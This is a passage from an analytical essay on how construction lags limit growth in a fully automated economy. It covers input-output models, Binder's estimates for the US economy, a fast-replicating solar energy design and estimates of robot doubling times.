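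Actual spending is often uneven. A 2016 paper on investment projects by Bambi and colleagues reviews conflicting estimates of its timing. One study of projects lasting four quarters found that 70% of the resources went into the first two. Others found that builders spend almost nothing during planning and much more during construction, and some found that spending is highest at the beginning and end, or in the middle. If owners with a = 1 spend 70% of the price in the first half of a one-year build, the economy doubles in 12.6 months, compared with 11.4 months if they spend 70% in the second half. The rule of thumb can therefore slightly overestimate or underestimate the doubling time at moderate growth.

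The doubling time depends more on whether owners can enlarge a project after it has begun. The equation above assumes that they cannot, so everything they spend on a factory goes toward a size chosen at the start. Bambi and colleagues assume that they can, and that money added in the last stage creates new capital as soon as the project opens. If owners spread their investment evenly over flexible projects with a maximum length of one year, the economy doubles in 11.6 months at a = 1, compared with 12 months for fixed projects. At a = 100, it doubles in 25 days, compared with 55 days. Flexibility removes the practical ceiling because some of the money pays off at once, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model.

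Bambi and colleagues support their claim that projects are flexible with a British spending review of 217 public projects, after which the government reduced or cancelled several. They also cite a study in which about 90% of 258 public transport projects needed more resources than planned, typically 20–40% more. Both examples show that budgets change during construction, but flexibility speeds growth only if the money added later buys extra capacity. A cost overrun usually pays for the same project at a higher price. Treating projects as fixed is probably the better approximation for factories and power stations.

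## Economies with many industries and many lags

A modern economy has hundreds of industries, each with its own lag. A lag lowers the growth rate only if it falls inside a self-reproducing loop, a set of production steps whose outputs the economy needs, directly or indirectly, to make more of those same outputs. Machine tools belong to such a loop because factories use them to make parts for new machine tools, while toys do not because no industry needs them to produce anything.

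### Lags inside and outside a loop

Take a loop of two steps. A factory makes m₁ robots, which start work τ₁ years after the factory opens. Each robot then makes m₂ factories, which open τ₂ years after that. (If several robots have to share the work on one factory, m₂ is a fraction.) One factory therefore leads to m₁m₂ factories after τ₁ + τ₂ years. In steady growth, the number of factories multiplies by e^(g(τ₁ + τ₂)) over the same time. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

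g = ln(m₁m₂)/(τ₁ + τ₂).

Suppose a factory makes ten robots in six months, and each robot makes 0.4 of a factory in eighteen months. One factory becomes four in two years, so the economy doubles every year. Only the total lag matters, so cutting six months from either step would reduce the doubling time to nine months.

If factories and robots produce continuously instead of in one batch, the result resembles the fixed-lag equation. Let each factory make a₁ robots a year and each robot a₂ factories a year, with the same lags as before. Steady growth then requires g · R = a₁ · F · e^(−gτ₁) for the number of robots R, and g · F = a₂ · R · e^(−gτ₂) for the number of factories F. Multiplying the two equations and taking the square root gives

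g = √(a₁a₂) · e^(−g(τ₁ + τ₂)/2).

This is the equation for a single kind of capital, with the geometric mean of the two production rates as the reinvestment rate and the average of the two lags as the lag.

Now suppose that some of the robots build holiday homes, which take two years. If the economy doubles every year, there were a quarter as many robots when work on today's new homes began, so people get a quarter as many new homes as they would if building were instant. But as long as people assign the same share of robots to building homes, the supply of homes still doubles every year, and so does everything else. A lag outside every loop lowers the level of consumption but does not change g.

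Technology determines which steps belong to the loop. While industry needs human workers, the loop in effect includes raising and training them, which takes about twenty years. Full automation removes that step. As Binder points out, the growth of an automated economy depends on automating construction, machining and assembly, not on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

### Input-output tables and the von Neumann growth rate

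Most industries belong to many loops. Steel goes into machine tools, power lines and the cranes that build new steel mills. Economists track these connections with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry.

Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945, as Binder recounts, Leontief used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then adopted the tables to study how fast industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. The US Census Bureau still surveys businesses every five years to gather data for the tables, and the newest full set covers 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and structures each industry holds.

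John von Neumann worked out the fastest growth rate that such an economy can sustain if it reinvests everything it makes. This is called the von Neumann growth rate. At this rate, all industries expand together in fixed proportions.

An imaginary economy with only two industries shows how the calculation works. Nothing wears out, and each industry needs the following capital for every dollar of yearly output:

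| Industry | Machines | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Construction | $1.00 | none |

Let x be the yearly output of machines and y the yearly output of buildings. To grow at the rate g, each industry has to add g times its existing capital every year. Machine output must cover the new machines that both industries need, so x = g · (0.5x + y). Only the machine industry needs buildings, so y = g · 0.5x. Both equations hold only if g = 1 and x = 2y. The economy can therefore double every eight months, provided it makes twice as many machines as buildings by value.

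An economy with the wrong proportions grows more slowly. If this economy made equal amounts of machines and buildings, a shortage of machines would limit growth in both industries to 0.67 per year, and two-thirds of the new buildings would stand empty.

Lags raise the capital requirements. A building that opens in τ years has to serve an industry that will by then be e^(gτ) times its present size, so the requirement for buildings rises by that factor. The same is true of machines. Replacing y in the first equation gives

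1 = 0.5g · e^(gτₘ) + 0.5g² · e^(g(τₘ + τ_b)),

where τₘ is the lag for machines and τ_b the lag for buildings. Each term represents one loop. In the first, machines make machines. In the second, machines put up the buildings in which other machines are made. A one-year lag on buildings lowers the growth rate from 1 to 0.76, but a one-year lag on machines lowers it to 0.64, because machines are part of both loops.

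For hundreds of industries, the condition without lags is

x = U·x + g · C·x + D·x,

where x now lists the yearly output of every industry. The table U gives the materials and services that each industry uses up per dollar of output, C the capital it holds per dollar of yearly output, and D the capital it has to replace each year. Output exactly covers these three uses and leaves nothing for consumption. A theorem about tables of non-negative numbers, the Perron–Frobenius theorem, guarantees a single growth rate at which every industry has a positive output.

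### Binder's calculation for the United States

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, published in May 2026, applies this method to 398 American industries. Binder starts with the equipment and structures that companies own, worth about $27 trillion, and adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities, because private industry could not work without them.

Two more industries, robots and computing, replace human labour. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the physical work of about four people, each of whom would earn $70,000 a year. A server with eight AI chips, including its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and does the mental work of about 130 people. At these prices, replacing workers slows growth only slightly. Without lags, the economy grows at the 0.79 per year mentioned earlier, compared with 0.85 if labour were free. If robots and computing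 cost ten times as much, the growth rate would fall to 0.46.

These figures assume that factories run around the clock except for maintenance. The rate would be 0.56 if factories ran as they do now, and 1.26 if they all ran for the full 168 hours of the week. The number of hours that factories run therefore matters more than moderate differences in the price of robots.

In the economy that grows at 0.79, construction would rise from today's 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Robots would make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%.

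Binder includes lags by multiplying the requirement for each capital good by e^(gτ), as in the two-industry example. The lag depends only on the good, so a factory building takes as long for a chemical company as for an electronics company. Binder uses just two lags, one for structures and one for everything else, which is mostly equipment.

Since g now appears on both sides of the equation, a computer has to find it by repeated guessing. It starts with a guess for g, scales up the capital requirements accordingly, calculates the growth rate those requirements allow, and uses the result as its next guess. For the two-industry economy with a one-year lag on buildings, a first guess of 1 leads to 0.69, then 0.78, and the guesses settle at 0.76 after a few more rounds.

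For the US economy with factories running around the clock, the growth rates per year are as follows:

| Lag on equipment | No lag on structures | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

A two-year lag on structures lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 17. Adding a six-month lag on equipment adds only one more month, because a delay reduces growth less when growth is already slower.

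The formula for a single kind of capital nearly matches these results. With a half-year lag on everything, the formula gives g = W(0.79 × 0.5)/0.5 = 0.59, and the full model gives 0.58. With a three-month lag on everything, the formula gives 0.67 and the full model 0.66.

When the two lags differ, we can use the equation that described an economy with slow chip plants:

g · [0.4 · e^(gτₛ) + 0.6 · e^(gτₑ)] = 0.79,

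where τₛ is the lag on structures and τₑ the lag on equipment. This equation reproduces all twenty combinations of lags that Binder calculated to within about 0.01. (The weight of 40% for structures is the one that fits the results best. Binder describes the two kinds of capital as having roughly equal weight.) The tables for 400 industries are therefore essential for finding the no-lag rate of 0.79, but once we know that rate, two average lags and the share of each kind of capital are enough to estimate the effect of delays.

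The equation implies that a short lag τ for goods that make up a share w of capital lowers growth by about w · g² · τ. Equipment makes up a larger share of capital than structures, so delaying all equipment by a month lowers growth as much as delaying all structures by six weeks. Construction still causes most of the slowdown in realistic cases, because structures take much longer to build than equipment.

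In Binder's summary case, mining and fossil fuels require twice as much capital as today, to allow for poorer ores and a more expensive energy supply. This lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70. Lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures lower it further to 0.59, which lengthens the doubling time from one year to 1.2 years. If plants ran all 168 hours of the week, the lags would reduce the growth rate from 1.20 to 0.95, a doubling time of nine months.

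Since the lag is taken to be half the build time, a six-month lag corresponds to a one-year build and a one-year lag to a two-year build, which is also realistic for current methods. With a one-year lag on structures, the two-lag equation gives a growth rate of 0.53 per year and a doubling time of 16 months.

### What the calculation assumes

The model uses the production methods of 2017, with robots in place of workers. Binder considers this conservative, since companies designed those methods around human workers and their wages. Better methods would raise the growth rate, so the computed rate is a maximum only for an economy that keeps the same methods. Because methods are fixed, builders in the model also cannot replace slow-to-build capital with a quicker kind, for instance by putting machines in tents instead of concrete halls, so the model probably overstates how much long lags slow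 growth.

Binder is less cautious about energy. Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy twice the present size would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the 1,500 billion barrels of oil that remain. An economy five times the present size could not rely on oil at all. The summary case allows for this by doubling the capital needed for mining and fuel, which leaves growth at 0.70 before lags. But in the same post, Binder calculates lower rates for power systems that could replace fossil fuels: 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, at the costs expected for 2030. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, referring to a fuller treatment in the fourth part of the series.

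The summary case is therefore probably too fast for an economy that has given up fossil fuels. With the same lags as before, the two-lag equation gives a growth rate of about 0.44 for nuclear power and 0.41 for solar power with batteries, which means doubling every 19 to 21 months. Nuclear plants also take much longer than a year to build today, which would slow growth further.

The model assumes other countries could reach similar rates, and Binder tested this with tables for 18 of them. These tables distinguish only 45 industries, which lowers the estimates somewhat. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable, growth with free labour and no lags ranges from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France. The United States is at the average, 0.54. The spread between countries that use similar machinery is larger than the effect of lags in the summary case, so uncertainty about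 capital requirements matters at least as much as uncertainty about construction times. Forethought likewise concludes that, with current technology, fully automated physical infrastructure could copy itself about once a year.

The calculations so far assume that owners reinvest all their output. Binder calculates that if they kept half of it for consumption, the economy and the supply of consumer goods would both double every 20 months. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, saving instead depends on how people value present and future consumption. This lowers the growth rate in the summary case from 0.59 to 0.32 per year, a doubling time of 2.2 years. Consumption therefore slows this economy much more than construction does. The results match the earlier formula g = (r − ρ)/σ with σ = 1.5 and a discount rate ρ of 10% a year.

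Binder suspects that competition would push saving above this level. If two equally large countries could each grow at 0.80 but one consumed half its output, the other would produce more than twice as much after two years. That is a good reason to expect high saving between rivals, but little reason to expect it in a world where one country or company has no serious competitor.

### From today's industries to the fastest-growing ones

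The von Neumann rate describes an economy whose industries already have the right proportions. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine builders, so its proportions would have to change before it could grow at that rate. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long this change would take.

It begins with a simple model. Each year, investors put a share q of today's output Y into a new, fully automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. The capital K of that sector grows according to

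dK/dt = gK + qY,

and if it starts from nothing, K(t) = (qY/g) · (e^(gt) − 1). Let k be the capital needed to produce one dollar of output a year. Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy, so that K = kY. This happens after

t = ln(1 + gk/q)/g

years. The United States spends about 13% of its output on physical capital. If all of that went into the automated sector, Binder finds, output would double in about five years. If only 0.1% did, it would take about twelve. The difference is small because the share q appears inside a logarithm. A small group of investors could thus start the process, although it would take them longer.

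The full model covers 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much each industry should produce and where to install new capital, without letting anyone's consumption fall below its present level. According to the turnpike theorem, a planner with enough time should first bring the economy close to its fastest-growing proportions, whatever the final goal, and turn to that goal only near the end, just as a driver on a long journey saves time by taking the motorway even if it is not the most direct route.

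Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because everything else needs energy. Machinery and metal production would double within months, since both are small today compared with what fast growth requires. Energy production would take longest of the important sectors, because it is already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of capital.

With factories running around the clock, no lags and no growth in consumption, energy production doubles after 2.4 years. The second doubling takes 1.4 years and the third 1.1, close to the model's long-run doubling time of about one year. Lags and consumption slow the process:

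| Share of output saved | Lag on all capital | First doubling of energy production | Further time for the second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | None | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years | more than 3.3 years |

Binder considers a first doubling in four to five years most plausible, and the second would take about half as long. Saving more than about 70% of output would not speed up the transition, because at that rate the machine builders are already expanding as fast as they can.

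The lag matters much more in the transition than afterwards. At a saving share of 50%, a six-month lag adds 1.7 years to the first doubling but only about five months to the second. This is probably because the industries have to expand partly one after another. Machine builders need new plants before they can equip more steel mills and building firms, which then supply the power plants. Each round of construction takes at least one lag. The model also starts with no capacity under construction.

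Converting existing buildings and machines would save at most a few months. The United States has fixed assets worth about $50 trillion, but most of them are in use, and houses cannot easily be converted into steel mills. Robot production would not delay the transition. In the model, the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years, and making them takes few resources compared with producing energy and metals.

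The start could be slower than the model implies, because investors may take time to redirect their money and builders have to learn to use automated equipment. It could also be faster, because companies may already have moved towards robots and heavy industry by the time AI can do all human work. Binder mentions both possibilities but leaves them out of the model because either would be hard to estimate.

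### Objections

Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is an interview with Binder about the series. Vasco Grilo, who reposted it, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. This is fair, because the input-output calculation assumes full automation and heavy reinvestment. Binder partly concedes the point, writing that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but only if full automation does not happen.

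Binder also argues that governments would find it hard to prevent such growth. If one country bans the robots, another can build them and soon become far richer, so Binder expects that "someone would say yes." The production data neither support nor contradict this argument, which depends on political judgments.

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that industry produces things because somebody eventually wants them, so as long as humans remain in control, output cannot grow faster than human demand. The reader gave the example that nobody buys a car every other day. Another reader replied that automated factories can keep building factories without any consumers, for example during an arms race between countries. The first reader thought such cases were possible but unlike normal economic growth.

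Output could double several times before this disagreement matters. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. After that, continued growth at the same speed would depend on new wants, rivalry between states or enormous projects. The objection is therefore stronger against decades of explosive growth than against its first few years.

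Some tasks may also resist automation. Binder replies that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could take it over, and production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before labour ran short. This assumes that displaced workers can learn the remaining work, which may be difficult if it requires rare skills. It also matters whether the task is inside the loop. An economy that still needs human singers can grow as fast as one that does not, but a shortage of people who can repair machine tools would eventually slow growth throughout the economy.

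Using one average lag for all equipment may hide slower items that the loop requires. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, for example, gives lead times of 12 to 18 months for the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Like slow chip plants, these machines would matter mainly during the transition, when a shortage could delay the first doubling.

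## How far lags can be shortened

Builders choose their construction times, at least partly. They accept long waits today because they lose little by waiting, but in an economy that grew much faster they would have good reason to switch to quicker methods, which would raise the maximum growth rate.

### Choosing between slow and fast techniques

Suppose owners can choose between two techniques. The first has a reinvestment rate a of 2 per year and a lag of two years. The second has an a of only 1 per year but a lag of three months. Without lags, the first would grow twice as fast. With lags, the first grows at 0.60 per year and doubles every fourteen months, while the second, though less productive, grows at 0.82 per year and doubles every ten months.

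Investors compare machines by what their future output is worth today, which at an interest rate r is (A/r) · e^(−rτ), as in the earlier model of saving. The slow machine produces twice as much but starts 21 months later, so it is worth 2 · e^(−1.75r) times as much as the quick one, or 1.83 times as much at an interest rate of 5%. The two are worth the same at a rate of 0.40 per year, and at 0.82 the slow machine is worth less than half as much.

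Doubling a machine's output justifies an extra wait of at most 0.693/r years, where r is the annual interest rate. At 5% interest, that is about 14 years. In an economy that reinvests all its output, r equals the growth rate, so the longest wait worth accepting is one doubling time.

Finishing a factory six months earlier justifies paying up to e^(r/2) times as much for it, where r is the annual interest rate. That is 2.5% more at today's interest rates and 35% more in an economy that grows at 0.6 per year. Most factories today take one to two years to build partly because few owners would pay much to have them sooner.

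*It's Time for a Self-Reproducing Machine* proposes a similar tradeoff for the Autofac, a machine that would build copies of itself. The design includes simplifications that make the machine less efficient, mainly to shorten replication time and secondarily to reduce size, cost or complexity. The machine must still be efficient enough that its products are worth more than the inputs it consumes.

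### Roundabout production

The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk argued in the 1880s that "roundabout" methods, in which people first make tools and then use them, generally produce more but take longer. A farmer who lives some way from a spring can walk there and drink from cupped hands, carve a bucket, or build a wooden channel that carries the water to the house. The channel supplies the most water, but the farmer has to work for a long time before it supplies any.

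Knut Wicksell, a Swedish economist, worked out how long such a wait should last, using the example of wine that improves with age. The owner should keep the wine as long as its value rises by a larger percentage each year than the interest rate, so a higher interest rate favours a shorter wait. If the annual gain falls to 10% by the fifth year and to 5% by the tenth, the owner sells after five years when interest is 10% and after ten when it is 5%.

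This rule is reliable when all the spending comes at one date, but it can fail when a project needs inputs at several dates. In an example Paul Samuelson gave in 1966, one method needs 7 units of labour two periods before the product is ready, and the other needs 2 units three periods before and 6 units one period before. The first method is cheaper when interest is below 50% per period, the second is cheaper between 50% and 100%, and the first is cheaper again above 100%. At very high rates, the method that starts latest is always cheapest, because the cost of the earliest input grows fastest as the rate rises.

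Fast growth also makes durability less valuable. If a machine's output is constant until it wears out, then at an interest rate of 0.05 per year, a machine that lasts 25 years is worth about 15 times as much as one that lasts a year. At a rate of 1 per year it is worth only 1.6 times as much, and at 16 per year the two are worth practically the same. In a discussion of Forethought's research note, a critic argued that high interest rates would make new mines too expensive to finance. One of the note's authors replied that builders could save money by making less durable capital.

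### A solar power system built for speed

The fourth part of Binder's series, published in June 2026, applies these ideas to energy. Its subject is how quickly an energy system could reproduce itself if its designers cared about little besides speed and had decades of engineering progress to draw on.

Binder starts from the energy payback time, the time a system needs to produce as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day, its payback time T is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than 1/T, or 10% a day, even if nothing else limits its growth, because the energy for new panels has to come from existing ones.

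Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, mostly because they contain enough glass and metal to survive decades outdoors. Binder's panel, which has to last only one year, is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick that robots would roll out over the ground and fix with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so well that each layer can be half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre weighs 100 grams with its staples and takes 4.1 MJ to make. At a sunny site it delivers 40 watts averaged over day and night, so it generates that energy in 28 hours.

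Building the equipment to move and store the power takes far more energy than making the panels. With storage for the night and a 1,000 km transmission line, the whole system takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it, and nearly two-thirds of that energy goes into cables, converters and pylons. With a 3,000 km line, it takes 28 days.

Several of Binder's design choices sacrifice efficiency for speed. The converters use ordinary silicon switches, which make their iron cores 2.7 times heavier, because the better material, silicon carbide, grows too slowly. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion, but lithium-ion batteries take roughly ten times as much material. Binder leaves nuclear power out of the design because large reactors take so long to build.

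The estimates rely on some unproven technology. Nobody yet makes the two-layer perovskite cells on a commercial scale, and researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours. The estimates otherwise assume that making each kilogram of material takes as much energy as it does today. If it took only the thermodynamic minimum, the 1,000 km system would need 3.4 days to generate the energy used to make it. Industry may never get close to that minimum, since the best iron and aluminium plants still use about twice as much after decades of effort.

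### When lags outweigh payback times

A payback time leaves out when the energy is needed. Like any other input, energy committed ℓ days early costs e^(gℓ) times as much in an economy that grows at the rate g. If w(ℓ) is the share of the energy committed ℓ days ahead, the highest possible growth rate satisfies

g · T · ∫ e^(gℓ) · w(ℓ) dℓ = 1.

This is the equation for machines that need all their inputs, with 1/T as the reinvestment rate.

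Binder first assumes that all the factories stand next to each other and that materials never wait between steps. The average lag is then only about two days. Refining copper and nickel takes a week, but these metals account for 4% of the energy. Most of the energy is used a day or two before the solar field first produces power, partly because a field finished at sunset can't produce any until sunrise.

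| Design | Payback time | Average lag | Maximum growth per year without lags | Maximum growth per year with lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km line, with storage | 10.4 days | 2.4 days | 35 | 29 |
| No long line, with storage | 4.3 days | 2.7 days | 85 | 54 |
| No long line or storage | 1.7 days | 1.8 days | 210 | 109 |
| No long line or storage, at the thermodynamic minimum | 0.4 days | 1.4 days | 827 | 278 |

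The lag hardly changes from row to row, but it lowers the maximum growth rate by a sixth in the first row, by half in the third and by two-thirds in the last. Binder concludes that lags become the binding limit as payback times shrink.

In the fixed-lag equation, shortening the lag τ by 1% speeds growth more than shortening the payback time T by 1% if gτ is greater than 1. This is the case when the lag is more than 2.7 times the payback time. None of the lags in the first three rows is that long.

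Real supply chains would add dead time, in which materials sit in a truck, a warehouse or a queue. Energy passes through two or three links between the mine and the finished solar field, so each day of dead time per link adds two or three days to the lag. With 2.5 links in the 1,000 km system with storage, the fixed-lag formula gives a doubling time of 8.7 days with no dead time, 10 days with one day per link, and 19 days with ten. At ten days per link, the lag averages 27 days, and shortening it helps about as much as saving energy. For the smallest system in the third row, the two help about equally when dead time is little more than a day per link.

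Binder expects that AI could cut most of these delays to less than a day, although some raw materials would still have to travel long distances.

### Counting the factories

So far, the factories that make the panels and cables have been free. Suppose that a product takes ε MJ to make directly, on a machine that took E MJ to build and produces q units a day. In an economy that grows at the rate g, the number of machines has to grow at that rate too, which takes gE/q for every unit produced. The total energy per unit is therefore

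ε + gE/q.

The faster the economy grows, the more energy goes into building machines. Binder defines a machine's breakeven time, b = E/(qε), as how long it must run before the energy that has gone into its products equals the energy used to build it. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes 2.6 million MJ to build. It makes 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes 62 million MJ, so it breaks even after about 16 days.

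If step i adds Tᵢ to the payback time when machines are free, it adds Tᵢ(1 + gbᵢ) when they are not. Adding up all the steps gives the condition

g · (T + gS) = 1,

where S is the sum of all the products Tᵢbᵢ. For the 1,000 km system with storage, T is 10.4 days and S is 154 square days, of which aluminium smelting contributes 30%. The solution is g = 0.054 per day, or about 20 per year, which means doubling every 13 days. The lags in the supply chain and in building the factories lengthen this to 16 days. For the other designs, doubling takes between 9 and 23 days with these lags.

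The build times are the most speculative part of the calculation. Binder asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to estimate them, and most plants came out at two to three weeks, with up to five for the hottest furnaces. Even Tesla's Shanghai plant took 168 days. But the result depends on build times less than one might expect. If every plant takes the same time to build and owners spend evenly during construction, the equation gives these doubling times:

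| Time to build each factory | Doubling time of the energy system |
|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 16 days |
| 168 days | 32 days |
| 1 year | 7 weeks |
| 2 years | 12 weeks |

In the third row, there would be about 150 unfinished factories for every working one. The energy system could supply the energy to build them because within a year each plant produces many times the energy it took to build.

Claude also estimated how light the factories could be. As a check, Binder repeated the calculation with the amount of capital today's industries use, and the doubling time without lags rose from 13 days to 32.

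### Energy alone does not determine growth

These figures put an upper limit on how fast energy production could expand. They are not forecasts for the whole economy, because the calculation counts only energy and other industries may expand more slowly.

Binder's input-output tables show how far the limit set by a payback time can exceed the growth rate an economy can reach. The third part of the series removes capital that serves only human workers, which raises the no-lag growth rate of the US economy to 1.15 per year. Each industry's own payback time also limits growth, just as the energy payback time does. The strictest of these limits, for oil and gas extraction, is 9 per year, about eight times the rate the economy can reach. In a version of the economy that runs on today's solar panels, the limit for electricity is 0.64 per year and the actual rate is 0.48, so energy is the main obstacle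 in that case.

If energy were free in the first version, growth would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, because machine tools and steel would then limit it. Faster energy production is therefore necessary for very fast growth but not sufficient.

Growth at this pace also could not last long on Earth. The world now uses about 18 terawatts, and covering all land with Binder's panels would yield about 6,000. That increase is a little over eight doublings, which would take four and a half months at 16 days each. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out after two or three doublings, though seawater contains far more iodine, and Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible.

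### How soon robots could double

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote a year before Binder's solar design, estimates doubling times for robots instead. Its first estimate starts from the two years that American factories take to produce their own value. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four. After allowing for construction time and the cost of robot labour, they estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

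Their second method compares what a humanoid robot earns with what it costs. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, as well as the best humans, could do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Binder calculates a payback time of six weeks for a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour around the clock.

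Robots would take longer than that to double, because their price includes only a small charge for the factory. If a factory's owners normally recover its cost over ten years but the number of robots doubles every year, the charge per robot rises about tenfold. The term gE/q in Binder's energy calculation captures the same effect. Doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks, which Davidson and Hadshar expect to be very expensive. They therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

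The main text puts the initial doubling time at about a year, but the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years" and notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. All these figures assume that owners reinvest everything. A co-author noted in the comments that robots would take five times as long to double if people kept consuming 80% of output.

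Later doublings could be faster because production gets cheaper with experience. In most industries, costs halve after cumulative output has doubled between one and five times. In Davidson and Hadshar's model, each halving of costs doubles the growth rate of the robot population. They estimate that sunlight could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times the number built so far. By the time there were that many, doubling times would have fallen to a few days on cautious assumptions and a few hours on middling ones. They consider days or weeks a reasonable limit, partly because fruit flies and rats multiply that fast.

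This extrapolation works only if lags shrink along with costs. Suppose robots double every year with a lag of six months, and then become a hundred times easier to make. If the lag also shrinks to a hundredth of its length, they double in under four days. If it stays at six months, they double in 44 days. If robots become a thousand times easier to make, they double in about nine hours if the lag shrinks to match, and in about 27 days if it stays at six months. Experience curves describe falling costs and provide no evidence about how quickly construction times fall.

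Davidson and Hadshar expect lags to matter at the start. They think growth in robots will be slower than growth in AI software, where AI systems design better AI systems, partly because the robot loop has a longer lag. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as it has trained one, but it will need years to produce millions of robots, even after it has designed a perfect one. Building a complex factory also takes longer than training an AI system, which takes months.

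Their other reason is that AI technology improves faster than robot technology. They estimated that AI chips' performance per dollar doubles about every two years, but a reader calculated four to five years from the same data, and one of them agreed that this was probably right. That weakens the comparison for chips, though they still expect AI algorithms to double in efficiency in a year or less, compared with one to four years for robots.

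### Objections about energy and mines

A commenter on Forethought's research note argued that solar-powered factories would need at least a year to double, because studies put the energy payback time of solar panels at one to four years. Counting storage and the factory itself, the commenter expected several years. (If new panels start work at once, a payback time of one year allows doubling in eight months.)

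Another reader replied that no physical law requires a payback time of a year, since duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in a day or two. The commenter largely accepted this but predicted that panels could get lighter only until they became too fragile to survive a windstorm. Binder's design includes staples to hold the film down in the wind, but no one has built the panel.

lorentz manifold, another commenter, suggested a way to estimate doubling times from two numbers: the energy needed to make a kilogram of equipment and the power that a kilogram handles. For present-day industry these are about 100 MJ and 1 to 10 watts, which gives between four months and three years. Binder's panel takes 41 MJ per kilogram, not much less than 100, but it produces 400 watts per kilogram. The gain in speed therefore comes almost entirely from making the panels thin, as lorentz manifold had suggested.

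The solar design has about twelve hours of storage, which partly addresses a complaint from a reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* that four hours is too little. Twelve hours is enough for the night but not for a run of cloudy days. Tripling the storage would add about four days to the payback time.

Mines are a harder problem. One of Forethought's critics noted that exploring and assessing a deposit usually takes over ten years, followed by about two years of planning and permits and nearly three of construction. A Forethought author replied that robots can still double every year even if a mine takes three years to build, provided builders open eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before.

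This answer holds if the economy doubles every year, but not if it grows much faster. With yearly doubling, an input committed three years ahead costs eight times its price, which the economy could bear because Binder puts mining at only about 1% of output. If the economy doubled every 16 days, a three-year wait would multiply the cost by about 4 × 10²⁰. Such an economy would have to open new mines within weeks or get more from existing ones.

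### Objections about chips and complex machines

The most detailed case that lags are hard to shorten is *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant. It lists steps that more intelligence would not obviously speed up. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. Some equipment has to run for weeks or months before its faults appear. A silicon wafer can spend months passing through thousands of steps, and engineers have to study the finished wafers before they can adjust the process and try again. Raising the share of working chips this way has taken one to two years for the most advanced designs.

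The engineer expects that over the next two to three years, AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed, even with capable humanoid robots, would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity only from 14% a year to between 17% and 18%. The engineer calls this forecast a guess. The article is also careless with some figures, giving the output of the most advanced lithography machines as 65 per quarter in one place and 65 per year in another. Slow growth in the first few years is plausible, since new plants would barely have opened, but we can't infer from it how fast the industry could grow after several rounds of construction with methods chosen for speed.

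Even so, one slow component can matter a great deal when everything else is fast. The silicon switches in Binder's converters account for only about 1% of the energy needed to build the solar system, not counting factories. If they took 90 days to make, the energy invested in them could otherwise have grown about 50-fold in that time, in an economy that doubled every 16 days. Including this delay in the growth equation lengthens the doubling time to about three weeks. Designers would then have a strong reason to find a switch that could be made faster, even if it were much less efficient.

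Binder accepts that robots, vehicles and chips might slow growth more than energy does. They need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing than solar film or steel, and it is harder to work out from basic physics how quickly anyone could make them.

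## Lags and growth that would otherwise accelerate without limit

In some growth models, a larger economy pays for more research, which improves technology and raises output further. This feedback makes output infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Nothing real can become infinite, so the model must stop describing the world before that date. A fixed lag on the whole feedback removes the singularity, although growth still accelerates. The singularity can return if even a small part of the feedback avoids the lag, or if the lag keeps shrinking.

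### How output becomes infinite

Under ordinary reinvestment, an economy of size x adds new capital in proportion to x. Under increasing returns, it adds capital in proportion to a higher power of x:

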